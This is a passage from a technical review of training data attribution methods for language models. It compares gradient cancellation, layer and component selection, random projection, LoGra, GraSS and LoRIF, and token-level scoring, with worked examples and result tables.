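where $i$ runs over checkpoints and $z$ over training examples. The numerator adds up the sizes of all the individual pushes on $W$, and the denominator measures how far $W$ actually moved. If two examples push a parameter by 1 and −0.9, it moves by 0.1 and the ratio is 19.

Their clearest case is the bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, so nearly every example has a gradient for it. They trained a small convolutional network to sort news stories from the AG News dataset into four classes. Excluding the embedding, the network had 21,222 parameters, of which only 102 were biases. The biases received slightly more total gradient than all the other weights combined but changed about a sixth as much.

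To test whether cancellation made the scores worse, they removed the training examples that TracIn ranked highest for a given test example and retrained the network. If the scores are good, removing proponents should lower the model's prediction for the correct class, and removing opponents should raise it. They left the biases out and compared the layers:

| Parameters used | Cancellation ratio | Average change, proponents removed | Average change, opponents removed |
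|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embedding) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two later layers have more cancellation and much worse scores. Yeh and colleagues also emphasise that the first layer beat all layers together, but the evidence for that is weak, because the first layer did only slightly better on proponents and practically the same on opponents.

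Although word embeddings are a shallow layer, their gradients also reflect how the model used each word, because the gradient reaches them through all the later layers. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that all contained "not". The similarity of the gradients for that word was 0.34 when two examples used it to negate a liking and had the same label, −0.12 when the labels differed, and −0.05 when the second example used it in "not only". Texts that share no words still have some overlap in their embedding gradients, because every text contains the tokens that mark its start and end.

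The results on BERT, an early transformer, were much stronger. On a dataset of toxic comments, Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 of 50,000 training examples for each of 40 test comments, retraining ten times for each number removed. Removing the proponents found with word embeddings lowered the prediction for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for those found with the last layer. This drop is good evidence that the examples mattered to the model, which a retrieval test does not provide. However, on BERT they compared word embeddings only with last-layer methods and some simple word-based scores, not with the middle layers or the whole gradient. They also note that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

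AMD OLMo uses the same matrix for its input embedding and its output, so the matrix's gradient combines contributions from both. The embedding's accuracy of 0.231 in the Vienna test therefore does not isolate the first layer either.

### Testing layers by removing bad labels

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the case for word embeddings on larger models. They used four models with between 355 million and 7 billion parameters and eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They mislabeled 20% of the training examples in each dataset and fine-tuned the model with LoRA. They scored up to 4,500 training examples by their average influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained. If a layer's scores identify the mislabeled examples, the retrained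 model should be more accurate.

They ran this with TracIn, cosine similarity and DataInf (a fast approximation of the influence function), repeating each setup with ten random seeds. The table gives the TracIn results as win rates, which are roughly how often a choice of layers beat the others on the same dataset and seed.

| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
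| Word embedding | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The classification head, which turns the model's final vector into a label, does badly on every model, much as Yeh and colleagues would expect. But the word embedding does best only on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model. On the other three, the first or second quarter of the layers does best. DataInf gave similar results on the larger models, but on RoBERTa-Large it worked best with the last quarter. Vitel and Chhabra recommend early to middle attention layers for larger models, which is a fair summary if "middle" mostly means the second quarter.

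A layer's cancellation ratio did not predict accuracy after retraining. The rank correlation between the two was weak for every model and method, ranging from −0.4 to 0.3, and was close to zero on Mistral. The embeddings had the least cancellation, with an average ratio of 3.5 on Mistral compared with at least 15.6 elsewhere in the model.

This study differs from the earlier one in two ways. Vitel and Chhabra estimated cancellation at a single checkpoint, while Yeh and colleagues added it up over training. Vitel and Chhabra also removed examples that were bad for the validation set as a whole, while Yeh and colleagues removed examples that mattered to one prediction. The ratio may still be somewhat useful for explaining a single prediction, but it is a poor guide for cleaning a dataset.

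Vitel and Chhabra also prove that parameters with high cancellation can increase the difference between two examples' scores. Suppose one parameter has a gradient of −1 on a mislabelled example and 0.5 on a clean one, and a second parameter has gradients of −2 and 2 on the same examples. The second parameter's gradients cancel completely, so its cancellation ratio is infinite, but they also differ more between the two examples than the first parameter's do. For a validation example with gradient (1, 1), the first parameter alone gives TracIn scores of −1 and 0.5. Adding the second parameter changes the scores to −3 and 2.5, so the gap grows from 1.5 to 5.5.

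The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it counts any larger gap as an improvement. With a validation gradient of (1, −1), the scores become 1 and −1.5. The gap again grows, to 2.5, but the mislabelled example now ranks higher. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that the gap can also shrink. The example shows that high cancellation alone is not a good reason to discard a parameter. Some cancellation is also unavoidable, because at a minimum of the training loss all training examples' gradients sum to zero in every component.

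### Combining ranks instead of scores

One way to keep large scores from outweighing useful ones is to use only the order of the scores, not their size. Vitel and Chhabra tried two methods that do this. Rank ranks the training examples separately for every layer and validation example, then adds up the ranks. Vote gives $k$ points to the lowest example in each ranking, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most points are removed first. In the main experiments, $k$ was 30. Both methods ignore validation examples that the model got wrong.

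On Mistral, averaging TracIn scores over all layers gave a win rate of 0.27, worse than the 0.43 for removing examples at random. Voting with the same scores gave 0.81. On QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the retrained model's accuracy was 72.1% with averaging, 76.9% with random removal and 84.4% with voting. The gradients evidently contained useful information about the bad labels that averaging lost.

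Voting also made the choice of layer matter much less. With averaging, TracIn's win rate on Mistral fell from 0.59 for the first quarter of the layers to 0.27 for the classification head. With voting, it fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. The last layer's poor reputation therefore comes partly from how its scores were combined.

Voting may not help much with explaining a single output. It combines rankings from hundreds of validation examples as well as from different layers, but a single output provides only one query. The classification head has very few weight matrices to combine, so most of its improvement must have come from the validation examples. Voting over layers is still possible with one query, but it also discards useful information. In the example with components A and B, each would rank a different candidate first and the candidates would tie, even though the difference between their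 scores is much larger in A.

Voting does not always help. It made results with cosine similarity worse on Mistral, perhaps because cosine similarity already removes much of the variation in size. It also lowered accuracy in some settings on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

Llama 3.2 1B was the hardest case. In the main comparison, no choice of method and layers beat random removal. The best, DataInf on the second quarter of the layers, had a win rate of 0.64, about the same as random removal. It did much better on RTE, a small inference dataset, with 63.0% accuracy against 56.3% for random removal, but its average accuracy was lower on six of the eight datasets. The wrong labels did matter, since removing all the mislabelled examples along with some clean ones had a win rate of 0.97. The scores were bad at identifying the mislabelled examples and ranked many of them among the most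 helpful.

Vitel and Chhabra suspect that the model's 16 layers are too few, but they tested only one model of that depth. In a follow-up, they did beat random removal by using cosine similarity and voting on one LoRA matrix in either the eighth or ninth layer (p = 0.009 and 0.007). But these p-values overstate the evidence, because Vitel and Chhabra chose the matrix and layers that had caught the most planted errors, and they compared 18 combinations.

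### Why the studies disagree about the middle layers

Hinterleitner and colleagues found the middle layers least useful, while Vitel and Chhabra got some of their best results from those layers. These findings are compatible because the two tests measure different properties.

The Vienna test requires a layer to pick one text out of five with similar wording. Finding a wrong label requires much less detail. If a layer's gradients are nearly the same for all positive film reviews, they can help find a mislabeled review but can't identify a particular one. Middle layers that process abstract meaning could therefore be good at finding wrong labels and bad at the Vienna test. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

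A further experiment by Vitel and Chhabra offers some support. They fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral on generative tasks involving grammar and mathematics, then checked whether the highest-scoring training examples came from the same category as the test example. Early layers did worst, and layers around 20 to 24 generally did best, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. Vitel and Chhabra take this to confirm that the first layers are not the best. The result also shows that the best depth depends on the task, since the first quarter of Mistral's layers had done very well at finding wrong labels.

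The measures also differ. Retraining after removing 30% of the data tests the combined effect of over a thousand examples. A method can do well on this test without ranking any single example correctly, whereas the Vienna test counts only whether the original ranks first.

The two studies also took gradients on different parameters. Vitel and Chhabra trained LoRA matrices on only the attention query and value projections, plus the classification head. They never scored the MLP matrices, which include the most accurate type in the Vienna test, so their preference for attention layers does not show that attention layers work better than MLP layers. The most useful matrix in their experiments was one of the two that LoRA adds to the value projection, but the value projection itself was the least accurate component in the Vienna test.

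Vitel and Chhabra also froze the word embeddings during training, so the TracIn scores for that layer compare examples but don't estimate any change training made to it. Such scores can still be useful. In one experiment, Yeh and colleagues froze the embeddings and used texts with few words in common, and the embedding scores still beat the last-layer methods.

A layer that works well for cleaning labels may therefore work poorly for explaining a generated answer. Researchers would need to test their choice of layer on a task close to their own and on the parameters they trained.

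### Learning a weight for each component

Instead of keeping some components and dropping others, one can give each a weight. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, replace the TracIn product with

$$\sum_c a_c\,q_c\cdot z_c,$$

where $q_c$ and $z_c$ are the query's and the training example's gradients for component $c$, and the weights $a_c$ are non-negative and the same for every query. In the example with components A and B, the original would win if A's weight were more than 1.5 times B's. The same idea works with influence functions.

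The weights are difficult to learn because the right answers are unknown. Li and colleagues score all the training examples, treat the top $k$ as if they were correct, and adjust the weights so that these examples stand out more from the rest. To do this, they maximise the average score of the top $k$ divided by the norm of the vector of all scores. They recompute the top $k$ after every step and average the objective over many queries. Learning the weights usually takes less than a minute because the component dot products are computed only once.

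They tested the method on GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on Wikipedia articles, using separate texts to learn the weights and to evaluate them. One measure was the linear datamodeling score, the correlation between the effects a method predicts for different training subsets and the effects of actually training on them. The weights raised this score from 0.063 to 0.092 for TracIn and from 0.151 to 0.183 for the EK-FAC influence function. They therefore helped even a method that already corrects for curvature, but weighted TracIn still scored well below unweighted EK-FAC.

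A second test trained the finished model for one more step on the 128 highest-ranked examples and measured the increase in the probability of the query's text. The probability rose by 4.66% with plain TracIn, 5.60% with the weighted version, and 0.39% with random examples. Both tests measure effects on the model, so the weighted version's improvement is not just better text matching.

The method's weakness is that it learns from its own initial ranking, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of that ranking's biases. In the example with A and B, suppose the two candidates are the whole training set and only the top one counts as correct. With equal weights, the distractor leads by 2.0 to 1.7. Giving B more weight makes the distractor stand out further. Small adjustments from equal weights therefore move towards B and reinforce the mistake, even though putting all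 the weight on A would do better on the objective (0.97, compared with 0.89 for B).

Using many queries should reduce this problem if the initial ranking is usually informative. That may well be true for the human-written text used in the language-model test. But on AMD OLMo's own answers, the full gradient ranks a wrong candidate first nearly four times in five, so the method would start with mostly wrong examples.

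## Choosing components or projecting the whole gradient

When the expected example in a test is known, a more direct way to deal with weak components than learning weights is to try subsets of components and keep the subset that retrieves the most originals. Hinterleitner and colleagues did this and compared the result with random projection, which shrinks the whole gradient without favouring any component. They concluded that selecting components is more accurate and takes less compute. However, they selected and scored the components on the same queries, and they used an unusually compute-intensive form of projection.

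### Greedy selection

From the dot products stored for each component and pair of examples, together with the squared gradient lengths, Hinterleitner and colleagues could rebuild the cosine for any set of components $S$:

$$\cos_S(q,z)=\frac{\sum_{c\in S} q_c\cdot z_c}{\sqrt{\sum_{c\in S} q_c\cdot q_c}\,\sqrt{\sum_{c\in S} z_c\cdot z_c}}.$$

AMD OLMo's 113 components have about 10³⁴ possible subsets, far too many to try. The greedy algorithm first tests each component alone and keeps the one with the highest retrieval accuracy. It then tests each of the other 112 together with the first, keeps the best pair, and continues adding one component at a time until all 113 are in the set. It scores only 6,441 subsets, which took a few minutes. The algorithm never removes a component, so it can miss components that work only together.

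On the paraphrased queries, accuracy peaked at 0.998 with under 5% of the model's parameters, then fell to 0.993 with the full gradient. On the model-generated queries, it peaked at about 0.36 with a small subset and gradually fell to about 0.22 as the subset grew. According to Hinterleitner's thesis, the best subsets came mostly from the MLP matrices and the attention query and output projections. Three MLP matrices or fourteen attention matrices fit within 5% of the parameters, but the embedding does not.

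The shape of the curve is poor evidence for Hinterleitner and colleagues' view that the decline is a sign of weak components diluting the signal. The algorithm adds the least helpful components last, and the curve has to end at the full gradient's score because the last set contains every component. Even scores made of pure noise would therefore produce a peak followed by a decline. The height of the peak is more informative, provided the search has not inflated it.

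### Choosing and scoring on the same queries

Neither the paper nor the thesis describes a held-out set. The algorithm chooses components to maximise accuracy over all 988 queries, and the reported peaks are accuracies on those same queries. Some of the chosen components will have done well on these queries by luck, so both peaks are probably too high.

On the model-generated queries, the best single matrix scores 0.33, compared with 0.20 for chance, and luck can explain only a little of that lead. The best subset scores 0.36, but this further gain is much less certain, because it amounts to about 30 queries and the algorithm tried thousands of combinations to find that subset. On new queries, the best subset might do no better than the best single matrix.

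On the paraphrases, the best subset scored 0.998 and the full gradient 0.993, a difference of five queries out of 988. At least four of the full gradient's seven failures involved faulty paraphrases. The best subset missed only two originals, so it must have found the original for at least two of those faulty paraphrases, which is hardly evidence of better explanations.

On paraphrases, the order in which the algorithm picks components is also partly arbitrary. Many components score around 0.99, and accuracy can change only in steps of one query, so ties are likely. The algorithm printed in the thesis breaks ties by keeping the component that comes first in the list.

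A fairer test would be to choose the components on half of the queries and score them on the other half, much as Li and colleagues did with their component weights. This would take only minutes, because the dot products already exist.

A harder test would choose components using the paraphrases and score them on the model's own answers. Someone explaining a real output does not know the right training example, so they would have to use components chosen using other data. Hinterleitner and colleagues do not report such a test, and they use only one model and one dataset, so it is unclear whether the same components would work elsewhere.

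### How random projection works

Random projection multiplies the gradient $g$, which has $M$ entries, by a random matrix $R$ with only $d$ rows:

$$p(g)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,R\,g.$$

In the Vienna study, each entry of $R$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Multiplying the gradient by a row of $R$ therefore flips the signs of some of its entries at random and adds all the entries up. For the gradient (3, 0, 1, 2), the signs (+, −, +, −) give 2 and the signs (+, +, −, +) give 4. With these two rows, the squared length of the projected vector is (2² + 4²) / 2 = 10, compared with 14 for the original gradient. The average projected squared length over all possible signs is exactly 14, and using more rows brings a single projection closer to this average.

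Dot products behave the same way. The typical error in a cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$ when the cosine is small, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a suitable random projection will very probably preserve all the distances among $n$ vectors to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ if $d$ is at least of the order of $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$, regardless of the original dimension $M$. By one standard version of the lemma, about 6,500 dimensions would keep all the squared distances among the paraphrase test's 1,976 gradients accurate to within 10%.

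Hinterleitner and colleagues projected the full gradient to 11.8 million and 58.8 million dimensions, or 1% and 5% of the parameter count. On the paraphrases, the cosine similarity between the projected scores and the full gradient's scores was about 0.999. Accuracy was about 0.994, with one more query correct than with the full gradient. On the model-generated queries, accuracy stayed near 0.2.

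The projections reproduced the full gradient's similarities, as intended, including those that rank the wrong example first. Greedy selection could do better because it used the correct answers to decide which components to keep, whereas random projection uses no answers. When Hinterleitner and colleagues instead selected components to reproduce the full gradient's scores on the model-generated queries, selection needed about 55% of the parameters to do as well as the projections.

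The two methods can also be combined. A single matrix for the 1% projection would take up about 56 petabytes, so Hinterleitner and colleagues projected each component separately and joined the results. The greedy algorithm could therefore select among the 113 projected pieces just as it selects among full component gradients.

### Projection and inverse curvature

Preserving lengths and distances is enough for cosine similarity. Influence functions, however, also multiply by the inverse of a curvature matrix, and projecting the gradients means projecting this matrix too. With a curvature matrix $F$ and a projection $P$, the score (leaving out its sign) changes from

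$$g^\top F^{-1}g' \quad\text{to}\quad (Pg)^\top (PFP^\top)^{-1}(Pg').$$

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma alone does not guarantee that random projection approximately preserves this score.

Projection can fail even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The gradient (0, 1) lies in the flat direction, and its influence score with itself is 1. Adding the two entries projects the gradient to one dimension. The projected gradient is 1, so its length is unchanged, but the projected curvature is 101, so the score drops to 1/101. For the gradient (1, 0), the true score is 0.01 and the projected score is also 1/101. The projection mixes the flat direction with the steep one, which removes the hundredfold difference between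 the two true scores.

Hu and colleagues prove that, without any correction, a projection preserves these scores only if it keeps all the directions in which $F$ is nonzero distinct from one another, so it needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of $F$. With fewer, no bound on the relative error can hold for all pairs of gradients. For a very large model, an $F$ built from training gradients has a rank of roughly the number of training examples. A million examples would therefore need about a million dimensions, however small $\log(n)$ is.

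In practice, researchers usually add a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping or ridge regularisation. This limits how much the inverse can magnify flat directions. If $\lambda$ is 100 in the example, the true score of (0, 1) is 1/101 and the projected score is 1/201, so the error is a factor of 2 instead of 101. The number of dimensions required then depends on the effective dimension,

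$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda},$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are the curvatures along the separate directions. Directions much steeper than $\lambda$ count as almost one each, and much flatter ones hardly count. For curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 1, the effective dimension is about 2.5, not 4. An error of $\varepsilon$, measured relative to the two gradients' undamped scores with themselves, takes a number of dimensions of the order of $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. Hu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, Gaussian projections cannot manage with fewer.

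This guarantee covers only gradients that are combinations of the training gradients. The gradient of a new query usually has a part outside the space of such combinations. This part should contribute nothing to the score, but after projection it contributes some error. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

Hu and colleagues checked the theory on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The error began to fall once the number of dimensions reached about $d_\lambda$, but getting close to the best achievable linear datamodeling score took 10 to 100 times that many. Strong damping made the projection more accurate but could make the attribution scores less useful, because it suppresses the curvature information. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing $\lambda$ by how useful the scores are on validation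 data, then increasing the number of dimensions.

They did not test language models, and the theory covers only how well projected scores match unprojected ones. It is still a good reason not to apply the Vienna study's 0.999 to influence functions, because that figure comes from plain cosines, for which the lemma is enough.

### Four hours or nine hundred

The thesis reports 3.5 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to compute the component dot products for the paraphrased queries, and 927 hours for random projection. The 927-hour figure overstates the computing time projection requires, for three reasons.

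First, the total covers both projection sizes, about 158 hours for the 1% projection and about 765 for the 5% projection. Second, the study projected the same gradients repeatedly. Each query requires six projected gradients, its own and those of five candidates, but the whole test contains only 1,976 different ones. Hinterleitner and colleagues did not have enough storage to keep the projected gradients, but they estimate that keeping them would have cut the total to about 308 hours and the 1% projection to 53.

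Projection time depends mostly on the number of dimensions. Excluding the roughly four hours spent computing the gradients, the 5% projection took 4.9 times as long as the 1% projection, so the time is nearly proportional to the number of dimensions. The smallest projection their scheme allows has 512 dimensions per component, or 57,856 in total. If the proportionality holds, that projection would add less than an hour to the time for computing the gradients. Many studies use even fewer dimensions. In *GraSS*, Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) compressed whole gradients of small models to between 2,048 and 8,192 numbers.

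Projected gradients can also be stored once and compared with any later query. The dot products cover only 4,940 particular pairs of examples, so a new query requires computing its candidates' gradients again. One could store the selected components instead, but 5% of AMD OLMo's gradient takes up about 235 megabytes per training example, while a projected gradient of 4,096 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes. For a million examples, that is about 235 terabytes compared with 16 gigabytes.

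Selecting components does not necessarily save much gradient computation either. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, runs from the output towards the input, so it has to pass through all the later layers to reach a matrix in an early layer.

### Projecting before building the gradient

Ordinary projection builds the full gradient and then shrinks it. LoGra, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, introduced, does the shrinking first. It projects each token's input vector $x_t$ and error signal $\delta_t$ separately and only then multiplies them and adds up the products:

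$$\sum_t (P_{\text{in}}\,x_t)\otimes(P_{\text{out}}\,\delta_t),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other.

For an attention matrix in AMD OLMo, both vectors have 2,048 entries. Reducing each to 64 entries gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The two projection matrices have 262,144 entries in total, while a single matrix that reduced the full gradient to 4,096 numbers would have about 17 billion. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues estimate that the pairs of smaller matrices would take about 1 gigabyte and the single matrix 128 terabytes.

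In the theory of projected influence functions, each of the two small projections has to be accurate on its own. The number of dimensions that guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many dimensions instead of four.

Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU. At their fastest reported speed, preparing the stored gradients would take about 59 hours. The gradients filled 3.5 terabytes. LoGra then scored about 79,000 pairs of training and query texts per second. EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, scored 12 per second because it has to recompute the training gradients for every batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours for 256 queries.

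The accuracy tests for LoGra used only models small enough to retrain many times. In these tests, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods, including plain gradient dot products. Replacing the random projections with ones chosen to keep the steepest directions helped on two image classifiers but not on GPT-2, so the experiments on large language models used random projections.

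### Keeping a random part of the gradient

GraSS speeds up the compression by keeping only a small random subset of the gradient's entries. It adds each one, with a random sign, to a single position in a shorter vector. The amount of computation depends on how many entries it keeps, not on the length of the shorter vector. A version for weight matrices, FactGraSS, starts with the two short vectors, as LoGra does. To produce 4,096 numbers, it keeps 128 random entries of each vector, forms their 16,384 products and adds these into 4,096 positions.

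On GPT-2 small, this made compression more than three times as fast as LoGra with no loss of accuracy. The linear datamodeling scores for 4,096 numbers per layer were:

| Compression | Linear datamodeling score | Compression time |
|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.234 | 22.2 s |
| FactGraSS | 0.236 | 6.3 s |
| 64 random entries of each vector, no projection | 0.239 | 5.6 s |

The method in the last row does surprisingly well, given that it uses no projection and picks gradient entries at random. On GPT-2, the useful information therefore seems to be spread widely enough for a random sample to capture it.

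Choosing gradient entries at random is not reliable in general, though. For a transformer trained on piano music, 8,192 random entries scored 0.147, while a standard fast projection to the same size scored 0.401. GraSS, which projects a much larger random sample, scored 0.341 and took about 3 seconds, compared with 270 for the standard projection.

The speed-up also matters less on a large model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FactGraSS compressed gradients about 2.7 times as fast as LoGra, but the whole preparation stage was only about 17% faster. Both methods spend most of that stage running the model forwards and backwards.

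### Storing a rougher copy of a larger projection

LoGra compresses the gradient for each weight matrix into a smaller matrix. *LoRIF* approximates this smaller matrix by the product of one column and one row, so a 64 × 64 gradient takes up 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It can also sum several such products for a closer approximation. For the curvature, it keeps only the strongest directions, which avoids storing a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

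A single column and row give only a rough approximation. For GPT-2 small, they captured 38% of the squared length of the attention gradients and 30% for the MLP gradients. For Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, they captured 74% and 55%. With the same projection and curvature settings on GPT-2 small, this approximation lowered the linear datamodeling score from 0.353 to 0.207. But it cut storage from 2,298 to 17 gibibytes, and LoRIF can use the saved space for a larger projection.

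In the table, accuracy for GPT-2 small is the linear datamodeling score. For the two larger models, it is the average increase in the probability of the query's text after one more training step on the highest-ranked examples.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Storage (GiB) | Time per batch of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 | 20 hours |
| | LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 | 211 s |
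| | LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 | 287 s |
| | LoGra, small | 0.137 | 36 | 16 s |
| | LoRIF, small | 0.139 | 4 | 3 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 | 782 s |
| | LoRIF, small | 0.50% | 81 | 36 s |
| | LoRIF, large | 0.99% | 647 | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 | 1,088 s |
| | LoRIF, large | 0.39% | 1,335 | 844 s |

LoRIF can match LoGra's accuracy with a small fraction of the storage, or exceed it with somewhat less storage. It is sometimes no faster than LoGra, as in the large setting for GPT-2. EK-FAC, which does not project the gradients, is the most accurate on GPT-2 but is far slower.

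The queries for the two larger models were the models' own answers, so gradients of such answers can be used to find training examples that make the answers more probable. The full gradient scored near chance on this kind of answer in the Vienna test, but the two results are compatible because the examples found need not include the one that supplied the prompt.

The time per batch is also a small part of the total for someone who wants to explain a few outputs. With both LoGra and LoRIF, nearly all the time goes to preparing the gradients. For 2.2 million fine-tuning examples on OLMo-3-7B, preparation took 68 hours with LoGra and 72 with the large LoRIF setting, on one H200. For Apertus-70B, it took 180 and 200 hours on two H200s. LoRIF's faster scoring makes up for its longer preparation only after about 46,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B and 295,000 on Apertus-70B.

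These results also suggest that the millions of dimensions in the Vienna study's projections are not unreasonable in themselves, although an ordinary projection of that size takes a lot of computing resources. The large LoRIF setting for OLMo-3-7B starts from a projection of roughly 25 million numbers per training example, about twice as many as the smaller Vienna projection. This is practical because LoRIF never builds the full gradient and stores only about 320 kilobytes per example.

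### How many dimensions are enough

Increasing the number of dimensions in LoGra's projection fourfold, and then fourfold again, raised its linear datamodeling score on GPT-2 small from 0.137 to 0.214 to 0.312. *Follow the Gradient*, however, found that the number of dimensions had little effect on accuracy.

Curvature is a likely reason for the difference. LoGra uses inverse curvature, which can require many dimensions, while *Follow the Gradient* compares plain gradients. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Leaving out curvature can also lower attribution scores. On GPT-2 small, plain dot products of the projected gradients scored 0.058, compared with LoGra's 0.312 at the same projection size.

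*Follow the Gradient* also combines selection with projection. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, uses only the last four transformer blocks and stores 64 numbers for each of their weight matrices. The backward pass can stop after those four blocks, which avoids most of its computation. With this saving, processing 939,343 fine-tuning examples took about an hour on eight H100 processors.

To choose the number of blocks, the study tested how well gradient similarity to the training data predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. With four blocks, a newly solved problem scored higher than one that was not newly solved 68% of the time (chance is 50%). Two blocks gave 65%, and six or eight did little better than four. All of these options count back from the end of the network, where gradients take the least compute. The result therefore supports four blocks as a good compromise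 between compute and accuracy, but it does not show that the last layers are more informative than earlier ones.

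## How averaging over tokens hides the relevant words

Neither selecting components nor projecting gradients changes the contents of each component, where the gradient still sums contributions from every token of the document. If a 240-token document states a fact once, only a few of those contributions are closely related to the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging over the whole document obscures them. This token dilution resembles component dilution but happens inside each component. The paper's experiments show a large drop in signal, but they suggest that the choice of loss function and document length matter more than the number of irrelevant tokens.

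### Splitting a score by token

The sum over tokens that LoGra compresses also makes it possible to score each token separately. Position $t$ contributes to the gradient of a weight matrix $W_\ell$ the outer product of its output gradient $\delta_{\ell,t}$ and its input activation $a_{\ell,t}$. If these are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the contribution is a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). For the whole document,

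$$\nabla_{W_\ell}L(d)=\sum_t \delta_{\ell,t}\,a_{\ell,t}^{\top}.$$

The document's score therefore splits by token, just as it splits by component. If $Q_\ell$ is the query's gradient for the matrix, the score of position $t$ is

$$\tau_t=\sum_\ell \delta_{\ell,t}^{\top}\,Q_\ell\,a_{\ell,t},$$

and the $\tau_t$ add up to the full dot product. For an influence function, one first multiplies $Q_\ell$ by the inverse curvature.

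Grosse and colleagues used this split to colour the influential words in the passages they retrieved. They warn that a token's score does not measure the effect of deleting that token, because the input activation carries information from earlier tokens and the output gradient carries information from later ones. If the model gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may get the highest score even though deleting it would change little. The colouring also falls one token early. When "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the highlighted word is "President", where the model makes the prediction. They could also learn little from the sign of a single token's score.

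They also tried to estimate the effect of deletion more directly. They erased a token as a prediction target by removing its term from the loss. They erased it as an input by setting its embedding to zero, but did not find this formulation satisfying.

Later work made token scores faster to compute or defined them differently. *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024) compresses gradients more than 200,000-fold, so searching the stored gradients takes minutes. In its code, huawei-lin's *RapidIn*, token scores are off by default. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a token of a training text by how much its log-probability differs between updated versions of the model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025)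 varies the parameters randomly around their trained values and records which tokens' losses rise and fall together. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

These methods mostly use token scores to show which part of a document matters, but Yu and colleagues use the scores to change which documents rank highest.

### When averaging hides a signal

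Suppose five tokens in a 240-token document each score 1, and the other 235 have random scores with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. The document's average is then about 0.02 higher than that of an irrelevant document. But the random scores alone make document averages vary by about 0.02, so among thousands of candidates, many irrelevant documents would rank higher.

Averaging only the ten highest token scores would give about 0.86 for the relevant document and 0.64 for an irrelevant one, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The relevant document's lead would grow from one standard deviation to more than four.

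This works only if the relevant tokens already have high scores. If the five tokens scored 0.1 instead of 1, the top ten would be mostly noise. The standard training loss can cause this problem.

### Why confident predictions have small gradients

The standard loss for a token, $-\log p$, is also called cross-entropy. The negative log-odds loss compares $p$, the probability of the correct token, with the probability of all other tokens:

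$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p,\qquad L_{\text{LO}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-\log p+\log(1-p).$$

Their gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}.$$

For one prediction, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.01 times as long as the log-odds gradient if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and 0.7 times as long if the probability is 0.3. If two such tokens have equally long log-odds gradients, the lengths of their cross-entropy gradients therefore differ by a factor of 70.

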